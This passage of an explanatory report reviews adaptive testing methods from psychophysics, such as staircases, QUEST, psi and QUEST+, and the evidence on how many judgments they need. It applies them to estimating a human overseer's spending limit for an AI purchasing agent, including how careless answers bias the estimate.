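The last row is roughly the cautious limit from earlier, where the overseer rejects 5% of purchases. A staircase can target this limit directly, but would move only about once every ten answers.

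Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, avoids the waiting by moving after every answer and making the two steps different sizes. The staircase balances where

(step up) × P(accept) = (step down) × P(reject).

Moving up one step after an acceptance and down three after a rejection therefore finds the 25% rejection point, $44 in the example. Any other target works too, whereas the transformed rules offer only the few in the table. In Kaernbach's simulations, the weighted rule also needed about 10% less testing than the two-in-a-row rule. (The general equation printed in 1991 has the two steps the wrong way round, as Kaernbach later pointed out, but the worked rule is right.)

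The 5% point is still hard to find with weighted steps, because a rejection would have to lower the amount by 19 times as much as an acceptance raises it. If each acceptance raised the amount by a tenth of a doubling, one rejection at $23 would lower it to about $6, and returning to $23 would take 19 acceptances.

It is probably better to measure the spread and calculate the cautious limit from it. Two staircases together can measure the spread. One raises the amount only after two acceptances and settles at $47, while the other lowers it only after two rejections and settles at $87. For a logistic curve, the gap between them is 1.76s, so a measured gap of 0.88 doublings gives a spread of half a doubling. Levitt used pairs like this with five listeners who judged whether a voice seemed to come from the left or the right. Targets further apart, at 15.9% and 84.1%, gave about 30% less error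 variance for the same number of trials, which makes sense because questions near the middle provide little information about the spread.

### QUEST

A staircase with fixed steps chooses its next question from the last answer or two. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all of the answers. King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, set out how it works:

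1. Start with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible boundary before any answers.
2. Ask about the current best estimate of the boundary.
3. Multiply the probability of each possible boundary by the probability that an overseer with that boundary would have given the answer received. This is Bayes' rule, and the rescaled result is the posterior.
4. Use the posterior as the new prior and repeat, either for a fixed number of questions or until the distribution is narrow enough.

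The calculation in step 3 needs a complete response curve for each possible boundary. QUEST gets these by shifting a single curve along the scale, so the experimenter must choose the curve's spread and its rates of stray answers in advance. For yes/no detection, King-Smith and colleagues set the probability of a stray "yes" at 3%, close to the rate at which their subjects had responded to blank trials, and that of a stray "no" at 1%.

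Suppose the overseer's boundary is equally likely to be at 4, 6 or 8 doublings ($16, $64 or $256). The spread is half a doubling, and there are no stray answers. The first question is about $64, and the overseer rejects it.

| Possible boundary | Prior | Probability of rejecting $64 | Prior × probability | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $16 | 0.333 | 0.982 | 0.327 | 0.65 |
| $64 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.33 |
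| $256 | 0.333 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The posterior column is the fourth column divided by its total of 0.5. One rejection almost rules out the $256 boundary, but a $64 boundary is still quite possible, because an overseer with that boundary rejects $64 half the time.

The "current best estimate" can be either the mode or the mean of the probability distribution. Watson and Pelli used the mode, the most probable boundary, so the next question would be about $16. King-Smith and colleagues recommend the mean, which is 4.71 doublings here, or $26, and call this version ZEST. The mean works better in this case because $26 lies between the two likely boundaries. If the overseer accepts $16, the boundaries at $16 and $64 become equally probable, at 0.49 each. If the overseer accepts $26, the probability of the $64 boundary rises to 0.69 and that of the $16 boundary falls to 0.28. When King-Smith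 and colleagues worked through every possible sequence of answers, asking at the mean gave about a quarter less error after eight yes/no trials than asking at the mode.

Psychtoolbox's *Quest*, a widely used implementation, has functions for the mean, the mode and a chosen quantile of the distribution. *jsQUEST* runs the procedure in a web browser, which would be convenient for questioning overseers remotely.

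#### Where the prior comes from

King-Smith and colleagues based their prior on 18,944 thresholds that their laboratory had already measured. Nobody has such a collection for overseers, but surveys can provide a rough substitute. In the YouGov survey, 48% of likely users set their limit at $25 or less, and 81% at $100 or less. A bell curve on the doubling scale that matches both figures is centered at about $27, with a standard deviation of a little over two doublings.

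A prior that wide has little influence on the result. For an overseer with a spread of half a doubling, the prior carries about a fifth as much information as one ideally placed answer. It mainly helps choose the first few questions.

A narrow prior in the wrong place is more dangerous. Suppose ten questions are all at the true boundary of $64, and the overseer accepts five and rejects five. These answers alone give an estimate of $64. A prior centered on $8 lowers the estimate to $52 if its standard deviation is one doubling, and to $30 if its standard deviation is half a doubling. King-Smith and colleagues describe a similar effect for thresholds far out in the tail of the prior. In one example with three trials, the average estimate was five times too low.

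The original QUEST protects against this by dividing the prior out of the final distribution, so the prior guides the questions but doesn't affect the estimate. King-Smith and colleagues keep the prior in, because a good one makes the estimate more accurate on average across people. The original approach seems safer for an overseer with unusual views, at least until someone has measured enough overseers to know which views are common.

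#### What a wrong spread does

*Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* notes that experimenters often fix the spread because estimating it along with the threshold takes many more trials, but that a wrong value can bias the threshold. Setting the spread too low can also make the procedure too confident. If QUEST had assumed a spread of a quarter of a doubling in the worked example, the rejection at $64 would have reduced the probability of the $256 boundary to 0.0002, instead of 0.012 with the correct spread. If the overseer's boundary were in fact $256 and that rejection were uncharacteristic, QUEST would need several more answers to correct its estimate.

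Near the boundary, with a broad prior, the nth answer moves QUEST's estimate by about 2s/n, where s is the assumed spread. This is the same as the shrinking step of the Robbins–Monro staircase, so here too it is safer to guess the spread too high than too low. If the guess is too high, the estimate jumps around more than it should. If it is half the true spread, early errors shrink only as 1/√n, when they should shrink as 1/n.

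### The psi method

The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the spread along with the boundary. It chooses the question that is likely to reduce the uncertainty in these estimates the most, whereas QUEST places the next question at its best estimate of the boundary.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂(p), added up over all the possibilities. It is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Before each question, psi goes through these steps:

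1. Take a grid of possible boundaries and spreads, with a current probability for every combination. The grid might have boundaries from $1 to $1,024 in quarter doublings and twenty different spreads.
2. For each candidate question, predict the probability of a rejection. This is the average of the rejection probabilities for all the combinations, weighted by how probable each combination is.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what the grid would look like after a rejection, and what it would look like after an acceptance.
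4. Calculate the entropy of both results.
5. Average the two entropies, weighting each by the predicted probability of its answer. This is the question's expected entropy.
6. Ask the question with the lowest expected entropy, and keep the version of the grid that matches the actual answer.

At the end, the mean of the grid gives the estimates of the boundary and the spread.

The three-boundary example illustrates the calculation with the spread fixed at half a doubling. The three boundaries are equally likely, so their entropy is 1.58 bits.

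| Candidate question | Predicted chance of rejection | Entropy if rejected | Entropy if accepted | Expected entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $16 | 17% | 0.23 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| $32 | 33% | 0.55 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| $64 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of these three questions, psi would choose $64. A rejection at $16 would leave little uncertainty about the boundary, but it is unlikely, and an acceptance would reduce the uncertainty very little.

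Psi's choices change when the spread is also unknown. Suppose the boundary is known to be at $64, but the spread could be either a quarter of a doubling or a full doubling. A question about $64 is useless, because an overseer with either spread rejects it half the time. At $128, an overseer with the smaller spread rejects 98% of the time and one with the larger spread 73%, so the answer gives about 0.11 bits of information about the spread. In practice, both the boundary and the spread are uncertain, and psi chooses questions on either side of the boundary.

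*Validation of a Bayesian Adaptive Estimation Technique in the Stop-Signal Task* (Livesey and Livesey, 2016) reports this pattern in a study that used psi to measure how fast people can stop an action. Participants had to respond to one signal but hold back if a second signal followed, and psi varied the delay between the two. The most useful delay was often somewhat longer or shorter than the one at which people managed to stop half the time.

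Livesey and Livesey fixed the rate of stray answers at 4%. They considered it essential to allow for such answers, because otherwise a single error on an easy trial could disproportionately affect the estimate. They also found that the limits of the grid could be critical, while its spacing mattered much less. If a grid for the purchasing agent stopped at $512, psi could never estimate a boundary above that, whatever the overseer answered.

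Psi looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that would be more useful together. King-Smith and colleagues had already tried a related method that minimized the expected variance of the boundary, looking one or two trials ahead. Looking one trial ahead was only slightly more precise than asking at the mean. So psi's main advantage is that it also estimates the spread, and someone who wants only the 50% point may not gain much by using psi instead of ZEST.

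### Ignoring what nobody needs to know

Plain psi uses some questions to measure the spread, even when the experimenter doesn't need that measurement. Prins's psi-marginal method (2013) changes what counts as useful information. According to the Palamedes Toolbox's software documentation, *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, the experimenter can treat the boundary, the spread and each of the two stray-answer rates as a quantity of interest, as a nuisance, or as fixed.

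A quantity can be fixed at an assumed value or treated as a nuisance, which means leaving it unknown and not asking questions just to estimate it. If only the boundary matters, psi-marginal sums the probabilities across all spreads for each possible boundary and calculates the entropy of those totals. It may still choose questions that reveal the spread, but only when knowing the spread would help locate the boundary. The purchasing agent's cautious limit depends on both the boundary and the spread, so anyone who wants to find that limit should treat both as quantities of interest.

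Watson (2017) generalizes the approach in *QUEST+* to any number of unknown quantities, question features and possible answers. Despite its name, QUEST+ chooses questions much as psi does. Montesano notes in *QUEST+ for the OPI* that it selects them by entropy, whereas the earlier methods used the mean or mode.

QUEST+ could let an overseer answer "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never", and search for both boundaries between those answers at once. For each possible question, it would predict the probability of each answer and average the three resulting entropies. It can also vary several features of a purchase together, though each added feature increases the number of combinations to evaluate.

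Each additional unknown multiplies the amount of computation. A grid of 41 boundaries and 20 spreads has 820 combinations. With 41 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, that makes about 67,000 probabilities to calculate before each question. A computer can do this almost instantly, but including ten possible rates of stray answers raises the total to about 670,000.

*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does most of this work in advance by training a neural network. In each round of training, the network chooses a series of questions, and a simulated observer drawn from the prior answers them. One part of the network learns to estimate the observer's characteristics from the answers. Another learns to choose questions, and is rewarded whenever an answer makes the true characteristics more probable in the network's estimate. Because the training rewards the whole series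 of questions, the network can learn to plan ahead in a way that psi doesn't.

Huang and colleagues tested ALINE on simulated observers with four unknowns: threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. When the goal was to find the threshold and slope, ALINE was about as accurate as QUEST+ and psi-marginal. When the goal was to find the guess and lapse rates, ALINE and psi-marginal were much better than QUEST+, whose questions targeted the threshold and slope. ALINE instead chose very easy questions, on which a mistake is most likely to be a stray answer.

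Huang and colleagues report that ALINE computes ten times faster than the two older methods, but this would not reduce the number of questions the overseer has to answer. Because a person takes seconds to judge a purchase, the time saved would matter only in a problem with many unknowns. ALINE also needs retraining for each new prior, and the researchers warn that it may do worse with people who differ substantially from its simulated observers. That is a serious drawback while nobody knows how real overseers vary.

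### What the procedures take for granted

The procedures differ in how much the experimenter has to assume, and in what happens when an assumption is wrong.

| Procedure | Response curve | If the boundary moves | Settings to choose in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant stimuli | Any shape for the raw percentages, an S-shape for the usual fit | Blends old and new answers | List of levels |
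| Staircase | Must rise where the questions fall | Follows a gradual change | Start, steps, stopping rule |
| QUEST | S-shape with a known spread | Treats it as fixed | Prior, spread, stray-answer rates |
| Psi | S-shape with an unknown spread | Treats it as fixed | Prior, grid, stray-answer rates |
| Psi-marginal and QUEST+ | Any formula the experimenter supplies | Treats it as fixed | Prior, formula, grid |
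| ALINE | The formula used in training | Treats it as fixed | Prior and training simulations |

The staircase assumes the least. Levitt says that if the assumptions behind its settings are false, the procedure is less efficient but the result is still valid. Soranzo and Grassi similarly describe procedures without a fixed curve as slower but more robust to inattention. As the examples above show, a wrong assumption in QUEST or psi can shift the estimate itself.

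All the usual versions need a curve that rises, at least over the range they explore, and the curve for spending may not always do so. An overseer might reject a $4 pair of headphones as a probable fake, accept a $40 pair and reject a $400 pair. A staircase that began at $4 would get a rejection, move down to $2, get another rejection and end up stuck at $1. One that began at $40 would find the upper boundary but miss the lower one. A short fixed list of questions across the whole scale would reveal the problem before the adaptive questions begin. Someone who expects the curve to dip could also build that into the formula.

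QUEST and psi also assume that the answers are independent, meaning each depends only on the question and the overseer's response curve. This is hard to ensure with a staircase, because the overseer can notice that the price goes up after every "yes". Levitt suggests randomly mixing questions from two or more staircases to hide the pattern. For the purchasing agent, one staircase could cover groceries and another electronics, if the experimenter is willing to find a separate boundary for each.

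Levitt also describes a direct test of whether earlier answers influence later ones. Two identical staircases run side by side, but one staircase's questions always come after an acceptance and the other's always come after a rejection. If earlier answers have no influence, both should find the same boundary. For one person listening for a faint tone, the two boundaries differed by about 1 decibel. An experimenter could run the same test on an overseer and measure the difference in dollars, which makes it easy to see whether the previous answer's influence is large enough to matter.

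## How many judgments have these procedures needed in tests?

In perception experiments, 25 to 65 well-chosen questions have usually put the boundary in about the same place as a fixed list several times as long. Experiments on choices about money have needed even fewer. The spread is harder to measure, and even 64 questions were probably too few. None of these tests concerned AI behavior, so the numbers are only a rough guide to how many judgments an overseer would have to give.

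### Simulated observers

Simulating observers is useful because the researcher knows their true thresholds. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) compared six procedures this way in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*. They simulated a depth perception test in which an observer has to say which of two patterns is closer. Five of the procedures were adaptive: ZEST, psi, psi-marginal, and versions of the last two that keep rescaling their grid of possible thresholds as answers come in. The sixth was the method of constant stimuli. Each procedure had 60, 90 or 120 trials, and the researchers ran every test 2,000 times for each of 13 thresholds.

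These observers happen to resemble the purchasing agent's overseer. The depth differences ran from 1 to 3,000 seconds of arc, or about 11.5 doublings, compared with 10 on the spending scale. The formula for the response curves implies spreads of 0.09 to 0.86 doublings, averaging just under 0.5.

When performance improved steadily with the depth difference, all the adaptive procedures had a median bias below 1% and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the estimates) below 35% of the true threshold. The two psi-marginal versions did best, with an interquartile range of about 15% after 120 trials. For a $64 boundary, that would put half of the estimates between $59 and $69. Two measurements of the same observer would agree to within a factor of 1.5 about 95% of the time. Plain psi needed 120 trials to do as well as the psi-marginal versions did with 60, presumably because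 it used many of its trials to measure the spread.

Choosing questions more cleverly may improve precision only slightly. If the estimates follow a bell curve on the doubling scale, an interquartile range of 15% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.16 doublings. The theoretical minimum for 120 forced-choice answers is 0.14 doublings for an observer with the average spread.

Constant stimuli did much worse, with a median bias above 3.5% and an interquartile range above 50%. At 120 trials, the psi-marginal versions were 3.6 times as precise, partly because the fixed list spread its trials over nine levels across the whole range, so most trials were far from the threshold. Chopin and colleagues say that estimating the lapse rate, which they fixed at 1.75%, would have reduced the bias. They also acknowledge that experimenters would usually concentrate the levels around the likely threshold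 and repeat each one more often. But someone who has no idea where an overseer's limit lies would have to cover a wide range too.

#### When the curve falls again

Real depth perception can fail when the depth difference gets too large, so Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers whose performance rose and then fell. When the six procedures assumed that performance only rose, they all had median biases above 4,000%. An error of that size would turn a $64 boundary into one above $2,600, far above the top of the scale. Increasing the trials from 60 to 120 made little difference.

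The adaptive procedures all began with twelve fixed questions. The first of these used very large depth differences, at which some of these observers were close to guessing. If a procedure assumes that accuracy rises with depth difference, wrong answers to such questions can only mean that the threshold is very high.

The remedy was to add one more unknown, the rate at which performance falls. With this change, psi-marginal with an adaptive grid had an interquartile range of 26.3% after 60 trials and 15.5% after 120. The extra unknown made the results hardly any worse when the observer's curve rose throughout, at least with 120 trials. Including it is therefore a sensible precaution for judgments about spending, where an overseer might reject both a suspiciously cheap item and an expensive one.

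#### Observers who only guess

Chopin and colleagues also simulated people who guessed on every trial, and counted how often each procedure's results indicated measurable depth perception. When the procedures assumed a rising curve, this happened at most 1.1% of the time. When they allowed for a falling curve, the rate was 56% to 63% for constant stimuli and 21% to 34% for psi and its adaptive-grid version. For ZEST and the psi-marginal versions, the rate was about 4% after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120.

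Even the low rates offer little reassurance about overseers. Someone who guesses in a forced-choice test is right half the time at every level, which looks like a very high threshold. But someone who answers accept-or-reject questions at random rejects half the purchases at every price, so a staircase would wander around its starting point and could easily produce a plausible boundary.

### People in the laboratory

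Real people get tired, bored and distracted in ways that a simulation may miss. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022), in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*, compared three procedures on yes/no tasks. The analysis of each task included about 20 people. Participants judged whether a disk was larger or smaller than a reference disk, whether a striped patch leaned further left or right than another, or which of two patches had appeared first. The last two tasks were harder because the patches appeared at the edge of the visual field.

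| | Disk size | Tilt | Order of appearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with QUEST+ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Questions with staircases, on average | 76 | 108 | 115 |
| Questions with constant stimuli | 184 | 184 | 180 |
| Correlation between QUEST+ and constant-stimuli boundaries | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Spread from QUEST+, relative to constant stimuli | 22% smaller | 28% smaller | 37% smaller |

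The average boundary did not differ significantly between procedures in any of the tasks, so 64 questions did about as well as 180 by that measure. The counts exclude 64 practice trials that everyone completed first. The staircases used more questions than they needed because Paire and colleagues ran three at once from different starting points.

Paire and colleagues attribute the falling correlations to the greater uncertainty of harder tasks, but a correlation also depends on how much people differ from one another. In the order task, people's boundaries had a standard deviation of only two to three video frames, while the smallest delay they could reliably judge was five to eight frames. Even a modest measurement error could therefore substantially change how participants ranked.

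A hearing study shows the same thing more clearly. In *Validation of the adaptive scan method*, Lelo de Larrea-Mancera, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2023) tested 70 students over video calls, on the students' own devices. In one task, students listened for a very short gap in a burst of noise. The correlations between two sessions were only 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the adaptive method, yet 95% of repeat measurements should agree within a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8. The correlations were low because young people with normal hearing differ little on this task. For a single overseer, the error in dollars is more useful than the correlation.

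Lelo de Larrea-Mancera and colleagues also looked for the shortest test that would still be useful. Their adaptive scan presents a series of nine sounds from easy to hard, then shifts or narrows the range for the next series. They recalculated the thresholds as if each test had stopped after three series, or at most 27 trials, compared with 144 for the fixed list. For the gap task, the average threshold did not differ significantly from those of the full tests. When participants listened for a tone in noise, the difference was less than 1 decibel. They recommend the 27-trial version for screening, where a coarse estimate is enough.

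#### The spread needs more questions

Paire and colleagues consistently found smaller spreads with QUEST+ than with constant stimuli. They suspect that 64 questions were too few, and cite Kontsevich and Tyler, who found that a similar Bayesian method needed about 300 trials to estimate the slope reliably.

Underestimating the spread would be a serious problem for anyone setting a cautious limit. If the estimate were 22% to 37% too small, the purchasing agent's calculated limit would be $29 to $34 instead of $23, and the overseer would reject 9% to 14% of purchases at those amounts instead of the intended 5%.

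In the tilt task, Paire and colleagues excluded 11 of 34 participants, some because their estimated spread reached the highest value that QUEST+ allowed. They then removed three more as outliers. A perception researcher can exclude people who answer inconsistently, but an overseer who does so still needs a spending limit for the AI.

#### Can 25 questions be enough?

*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* reports that about 25 yes/no questions can locate a threshold with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.15 log units, or a third to half of a doubling. For a threshold estimated at $64, a standard deviation of 0.10 would give a 95% range of $41 to $100, and 0.15 would give $32 to $126. Tests on four people, one of them a co-author, gave similar precision. A version that also allowed "not sure" reached a standard deviation of a third of a doubling in 15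 questions. Overseers could easily answer "not sure" about purchases near their limit. More questions didn't always improve precision, as estimates from the plain yes/no version became more variable between 50 and 100 questions.

These methods measure sensitivity and separate out the criterion, but the overseer's boundary is a criterion. The same study shows how far a criterion can move. Observers looked for a faint pattern under instructions to be either lax or strict about answering "yes". Under the lax instructions, a correct "yes" earned eight points and a false one lost two. Under the strict instructions, a correct "yes" earned two and a false one lost eight. For one observer, the contrast at which they answered "yes" half the time rose from 10% under the lax instructions to 20% under the strict ones.

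That shift is a doubling, or two to three times the standard deviation after 25 questions. If an overseer's criterion for rejection shifted by the same amount, a $64 boundary would become $128. The person running the test therefore needs to settle what "reject" means, and how bad each kind of mistake is, before choosing the number of questions.

### Why forced-choice counts don't carry over

The counts from Chopin and colleagues and from the hearing study come from forced-choice tasks. An ideal yes/no answer gives about 2.8 times as much information as a forced-choice answer, so an observer with the same spread would need only about 35 yes/no answers to match the best result from 120 simulated trials.

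The difference may be even larger in practice. Earlier work cited in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* found that yes/no threshold estimates had 25% to 50% of the standard deviation of forced-choice estimates after the same number of trials. A forced-choice test would therefore need at least four times as many trials to be as precise. One likely reason is that badly placed questions are less informative in forced choice, because people can only guess when the question is well below the threshold.

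The rules for choosing questions don't carry over directly either. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) explains that a simple up-down staircase in a two-alternative task settles where half of the answers are correct, which is the score that guessing would give. For an overseer, though, the 50% point is a meaningful boundary.

This suggests that an overseer would need fewer questions than a forced-choice observer, but people may judge purchases much less consistently than depth or contrast. An overseer with a spread of two doublings instead of half a doubling would need sixteen times as many questions.

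*Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* warns that a result for one response curve may not hold for a varied population. It proposes choosing an acceptable error, then calculating how often a procedure stays within it for each kind of person. If an error of up to half a doubling is acceptable, any estimate between $45 and $91 is close enough. An estimate from twenty ideal answers would fall in that range 97% of the time if the spread is half a doubling, but only 74% if it is one doubling.

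### Choices about money, risk and harm

The well-tested quantity most similar to the spending limit is delay discounting, people's tendency to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020), people chose between a smaller sum now and $800 later. As with a spending limit, there is no correct answer.

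The researchers assumed that an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today, where k is the person's discount rate. Someone who is indifferent between $400 now and $800 in a year has a k of 1/365. The formula predicts that they would want about $739 now to give up $800 in a month, so an answer about one delay also provides information about the others. A Bayesian procedure chose the questions much as psi does, varying both the delay and the immediate amount.

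Ahn and colleagues measured each person twice in a session and calculated how closely the two results agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Among 58 students, the Bayesian procedure reached 0.9 after seven questions on the first visit and six on the second. It took 11 questions among both 35 patients with substance use disorders and 808 online workers. A staircase procedure did not reach 0.9 within 42 questions on the students' first visit, and took 39 on their second.

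The staircase was at a disadvantage, however, because it split its 42 questions among seven delays, six for each, and halved its step after every answer. A participant who took $400 by mistake on the first question would never see an offer above $387.50 for that delay. The Bayesian procedure could recover from a mistake and use every answer to estimate the same k. Someone overseeing a purchasing agent could get a similar reduction in questions across groceries, electronics and clothing only with a formula connecting the limits for these categories, and nobody has one yet.

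High agreement also doesn't mean that each estimate is precise, because discount rates vary so widely from person to person that even a rough measurement can tell people apart. By the procedure's own calculation, the standard deviation of a student's estimate was 0.14 to 0.18 doublings of k after all 42 questions, and that of an online worker's was about half a doubling after 20. These figures exclude people whose answers were especially inconsistent, including 71 of the online workers. When the students returned a month later, agreement with their first visit leveled off at about 0.8 within ten questions.

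Other discounting studies have used widely different numbers of questions. *Comparison of multiplicative and additive hyperbolic and hyperboloid discounting models* used six choices to find each point of indifference between a sure sum now and a larger, uncertain sum later. Its staircase set the size of each step by dividing the first step by the number of the question, as in the Robbins–Monro rule. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* used 35 questions and a Bayesian procedure. Ahn and colleagues mention a test with only five questions, but say nobody had rigorously evaluated its precision.

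#### Acceptable risk

Medical researchers use adaptive questions to find how much risk people will accept. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined having a 60% chance of developing the disease and being offered a treatment that would cut that chance to 20%. Depending on the participant's first answer, the researchers raised or lowered the risk of a side effect until the answer changed, then did the same for other risks. *Different diseases, different needs* applied this threshold technique to gene therapy, and *Risk thresholds for patients to switch between daily tablets and biweekly infusions* applied it to seven side effects of liver cancer drugs.

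These studies show that people can answer adaptive questions about what they would accept, even on serious subjects. But the technique stops when the answer changes, so it probably shares the biases of the method of limits. It needs few questions because it doesn't test whether the answer would change at the same point again. For the same reason, a single series can't measure the spread.

#### Moral judgments and AI

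Moral psychologists have studied similar trade-offs with fixed lists. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* used 42 choices between different combinations of money and electric shocks to a stranger, and asked how blameworthy the more harmful option would be. The researchers built the list around the indifference points of simulated people, so it covered a range of likely views without adapting to the participant. *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment* used 96 fixed choices in each condition, adjusting only the strength of the shocks to each person's pain threshold beforehand.

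No adaptive study of AI behavior appears to exist. The nearest evidence is probably a survey of Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, which used regression to find out who accepts more autonomy. Developers with more AI experience or a greater tolerance for risk were more likely to let AI make decisions without their sign-off, with odds ratios of 1.29 and 1.46 respectively. An adaptive procedure could use such information to choose a better first question for each overseer, but the survey doesn't show how many more questions it would need.

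### From judgments to minutes

Simple questions take about six seconds each. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* reports that 10 to 20 yes/no trials take one to two minutes, and Ahn and colleagues report slightly less time for the same number of money choices. An overseer could probably judge just an item and a price as quickly. A description of a few sentences might take 20 seconds to read and judge, but that figure is an assumption.

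The table assumes a spread of half a doubling and compares these times with the precision that the purchasing example allows. The staircase column also assumes steps of one doubling, which yield about 65% of the ideal information once the staircase is near the boundary.

| Judgments | Time at 6 to 20 seconds each | Ideal 95% range for the $64 boundary | Same range with a staircase | Ideal 95% range for the $23 cautious limit |
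| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 to 7 minutes | $47 to $87 | $44 to $93 | $12 to $45 |
| 60 | 6 to 20 minutes | $54 to $76 | $51 to $80 | $16 to $34 |
| 120 | 12 to 40 minutes | $57 to $72 | $55 to $75 | $18 to $30 |

The first 20 judgments are the best use of the overseer's time. Going from 60 to 120 judgments could take another 20 minutes and would narrow the staircase's range by only about $9. Narrowing the range for the cautious limit is a better reason to continue, since that range is still wide after 60 judgments.

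A real session would take somewhat longer. The most informative questions are also the hardest, and Ahn and colleagues warn that a long run of them can frustrate and tire people, so they mixed in easy questions once the procedure had narrowed its search. If one question in five were easy, an overseer would have to answer 75 questions to provide 60 informative judgments.

Long sessions have been a problem in perception research too. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* reports that tests of joint position that use the method of constant stimuli typically last about 45 minutes, while clinics need a result in under 15. At 20 seconds per question, 15 minutes allows 45 judgments. If the overseer were as consistent as the one in the example, a staircase of that length would put the boundary between about $50 and $82.

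## What do careless answers do to the estimate?

The precision figures so far assume that the overseer reads every question and answers it carefully, but real people lose concentration. A careless answer can do little damage or ruin the estimate, depending on when it comes and whether the fitted curve allows for such answers.

### One slip at $1

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer rejects a $1 purchase by mistake. A statistician fits a response curve by finding the boundary and spread that make the recorded answers, including this one, most probable. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the answers' probabilities. An answer with probability p lowers this sum by −ln(p), so an expected answer lowers it very little and a surprising one, such as the mistaken rejection, lowers it a lot.

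The $1 purchase lies 12 spreads below the $64 boundary. If the model doesn't allow for stray answers, the probability of a rejection there is 1/(1 + e^12), or about 6 in a million. The penalty for an answer is the negative natural log of its probability, so a mistaken rejection there adds 12, compared with 0.7 for an answer right at the boundary. The fit reduces this penalty by lowering the boundary and flattening the curve. But if the model sets g, the rate of stray rejections, at 2%, the penalty can't exceed −ln(0.02), or 3.9, and adjusting the curve to fit the mistake barely reduces it.

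Suppose the overseer judged ten purchases at each of three prices and rejected one at $32, five at $64 and nine at $128. The table shows the best-fitting curve with and without the slip.

| Answers and model | Boundary | Spread, in doublings | Cautious limit (5% point) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 answers, no stray answers allowed | $64 | 0.46 | $25 |
| The same plus the $1 rejection | $53 | 2.1 | $0.77 |
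| The same plus the $1 rejection, with 2% stray answers allowed at each end | $64 | 0.42 | $27 |

One mistake in 31 answers moves the boundary by only $11, but it more than quadruples the spread and lowers the cautious limit to 77 cents. If the spread is fixed at half a doubling, as in QUEST, the curve can't flatten and the boundary falls only to $59. A logistic fit then matches only the total number of rejections, so the mistaken rejection at $1 counts the same as any other.

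*Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (Bak and Pillow, 2018) treats inattention as a hidden state that is either on or off for each question, which gives another way to see why the allowance works. With 2% stray answers at each end, a rejection at $1 has a 99.97% chance of being a lapse. The chance is 15% at $32 and 4% at $64. The implausible rejection therefore has almost no effect on the estimate, while the others keep nearly all their weight.

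### Why early lapses hurt most

The order of the answers doesn't affect a final fit, but it matters a great deal while an adaptive procedure is running, because each answer determines where the next questions go.

Suppose a staircase starts at $1 and doubles or halves the amount at each step. The overseer accepts $1 and $2, rejects $4 by mistake, and accepts $2. The staircase then climbs to the boundary, where the overseer answers as in the ten-question run described earlier. The mistake adds two false reversals, at $4 and $2. Averaging all eight reversals gives $25, whereas the six real ones give $51. Dropping the first two reversals restores the $51 estimate. The mistake does more damage if the steps shrink after the second reversal, as Kaernbach recommends, because the staircase then makes most of the climb in half-size steps.

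QUEST can take even longer to recover. Suppose it starts with a flat prior, allows no stray answers and always tests the most probable boundary. If the first answer is a mistaken rejection of $1, each later acceptance raises the estimate by only about 0.28 doublings, so it takes about 22 acceptances to get back to $64. If QUEST allows 2% stray answers at each end, a stray answer becomes the more likely explanation for the rejection after about seven acceptances, and the estimate jumps up. A late mistake matters much less. At question 20, with the estimate near the boundary, one mistaken answer moves it by about a twentieth of a doubling, or $2.

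### The cost when the lapse rate is known

Even a model with exactly the right lapse rate can't recover the information that careless answers destroy. Let l be the error rate at both ends of the curve, so that P = l + (1 − 2l)F. At the boundary P is still one half, but the curve is less steep there by a factor of (1 − 2l). The Fisher information therefore shrinks by the square of that factor:

I = (1 − 2l)² / (4s²)

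Half of all random answers are right by luck, so random answers to 10% of questions produce an l of 5%.

| Answers given at random | Error rate at each end (l) | Information left at the boundary | Extra judgments needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1% | 96% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 81% | 23% |
| 20% | 10% | 64% | 56% |
| 40% | 20% | 36% | 178% |

Careless answers affect the estimate of the cautious limit more, because most of the useful questions for it are around $28, where rejections are rare and a careless one is hard to tell from a real one. If l is 5%, an answer at $28 loses 44% of its information, so it would take about 80% more questions there to make up for the loss.

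### Estimating the lapse rate

In practice nobody knows the lapse rate. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, examined what happens when researchers assume it is zero. In their first example, an observer in a detection experiment with six blocks of 50 trials has one easy trial left. If the observer blinks and guesses wrong on that trial, the slope of the fitted curve drops from 1.05 to 0.56. If the fit estimates the lapse rate instead of assuming it is zero, the slope hardly changes.

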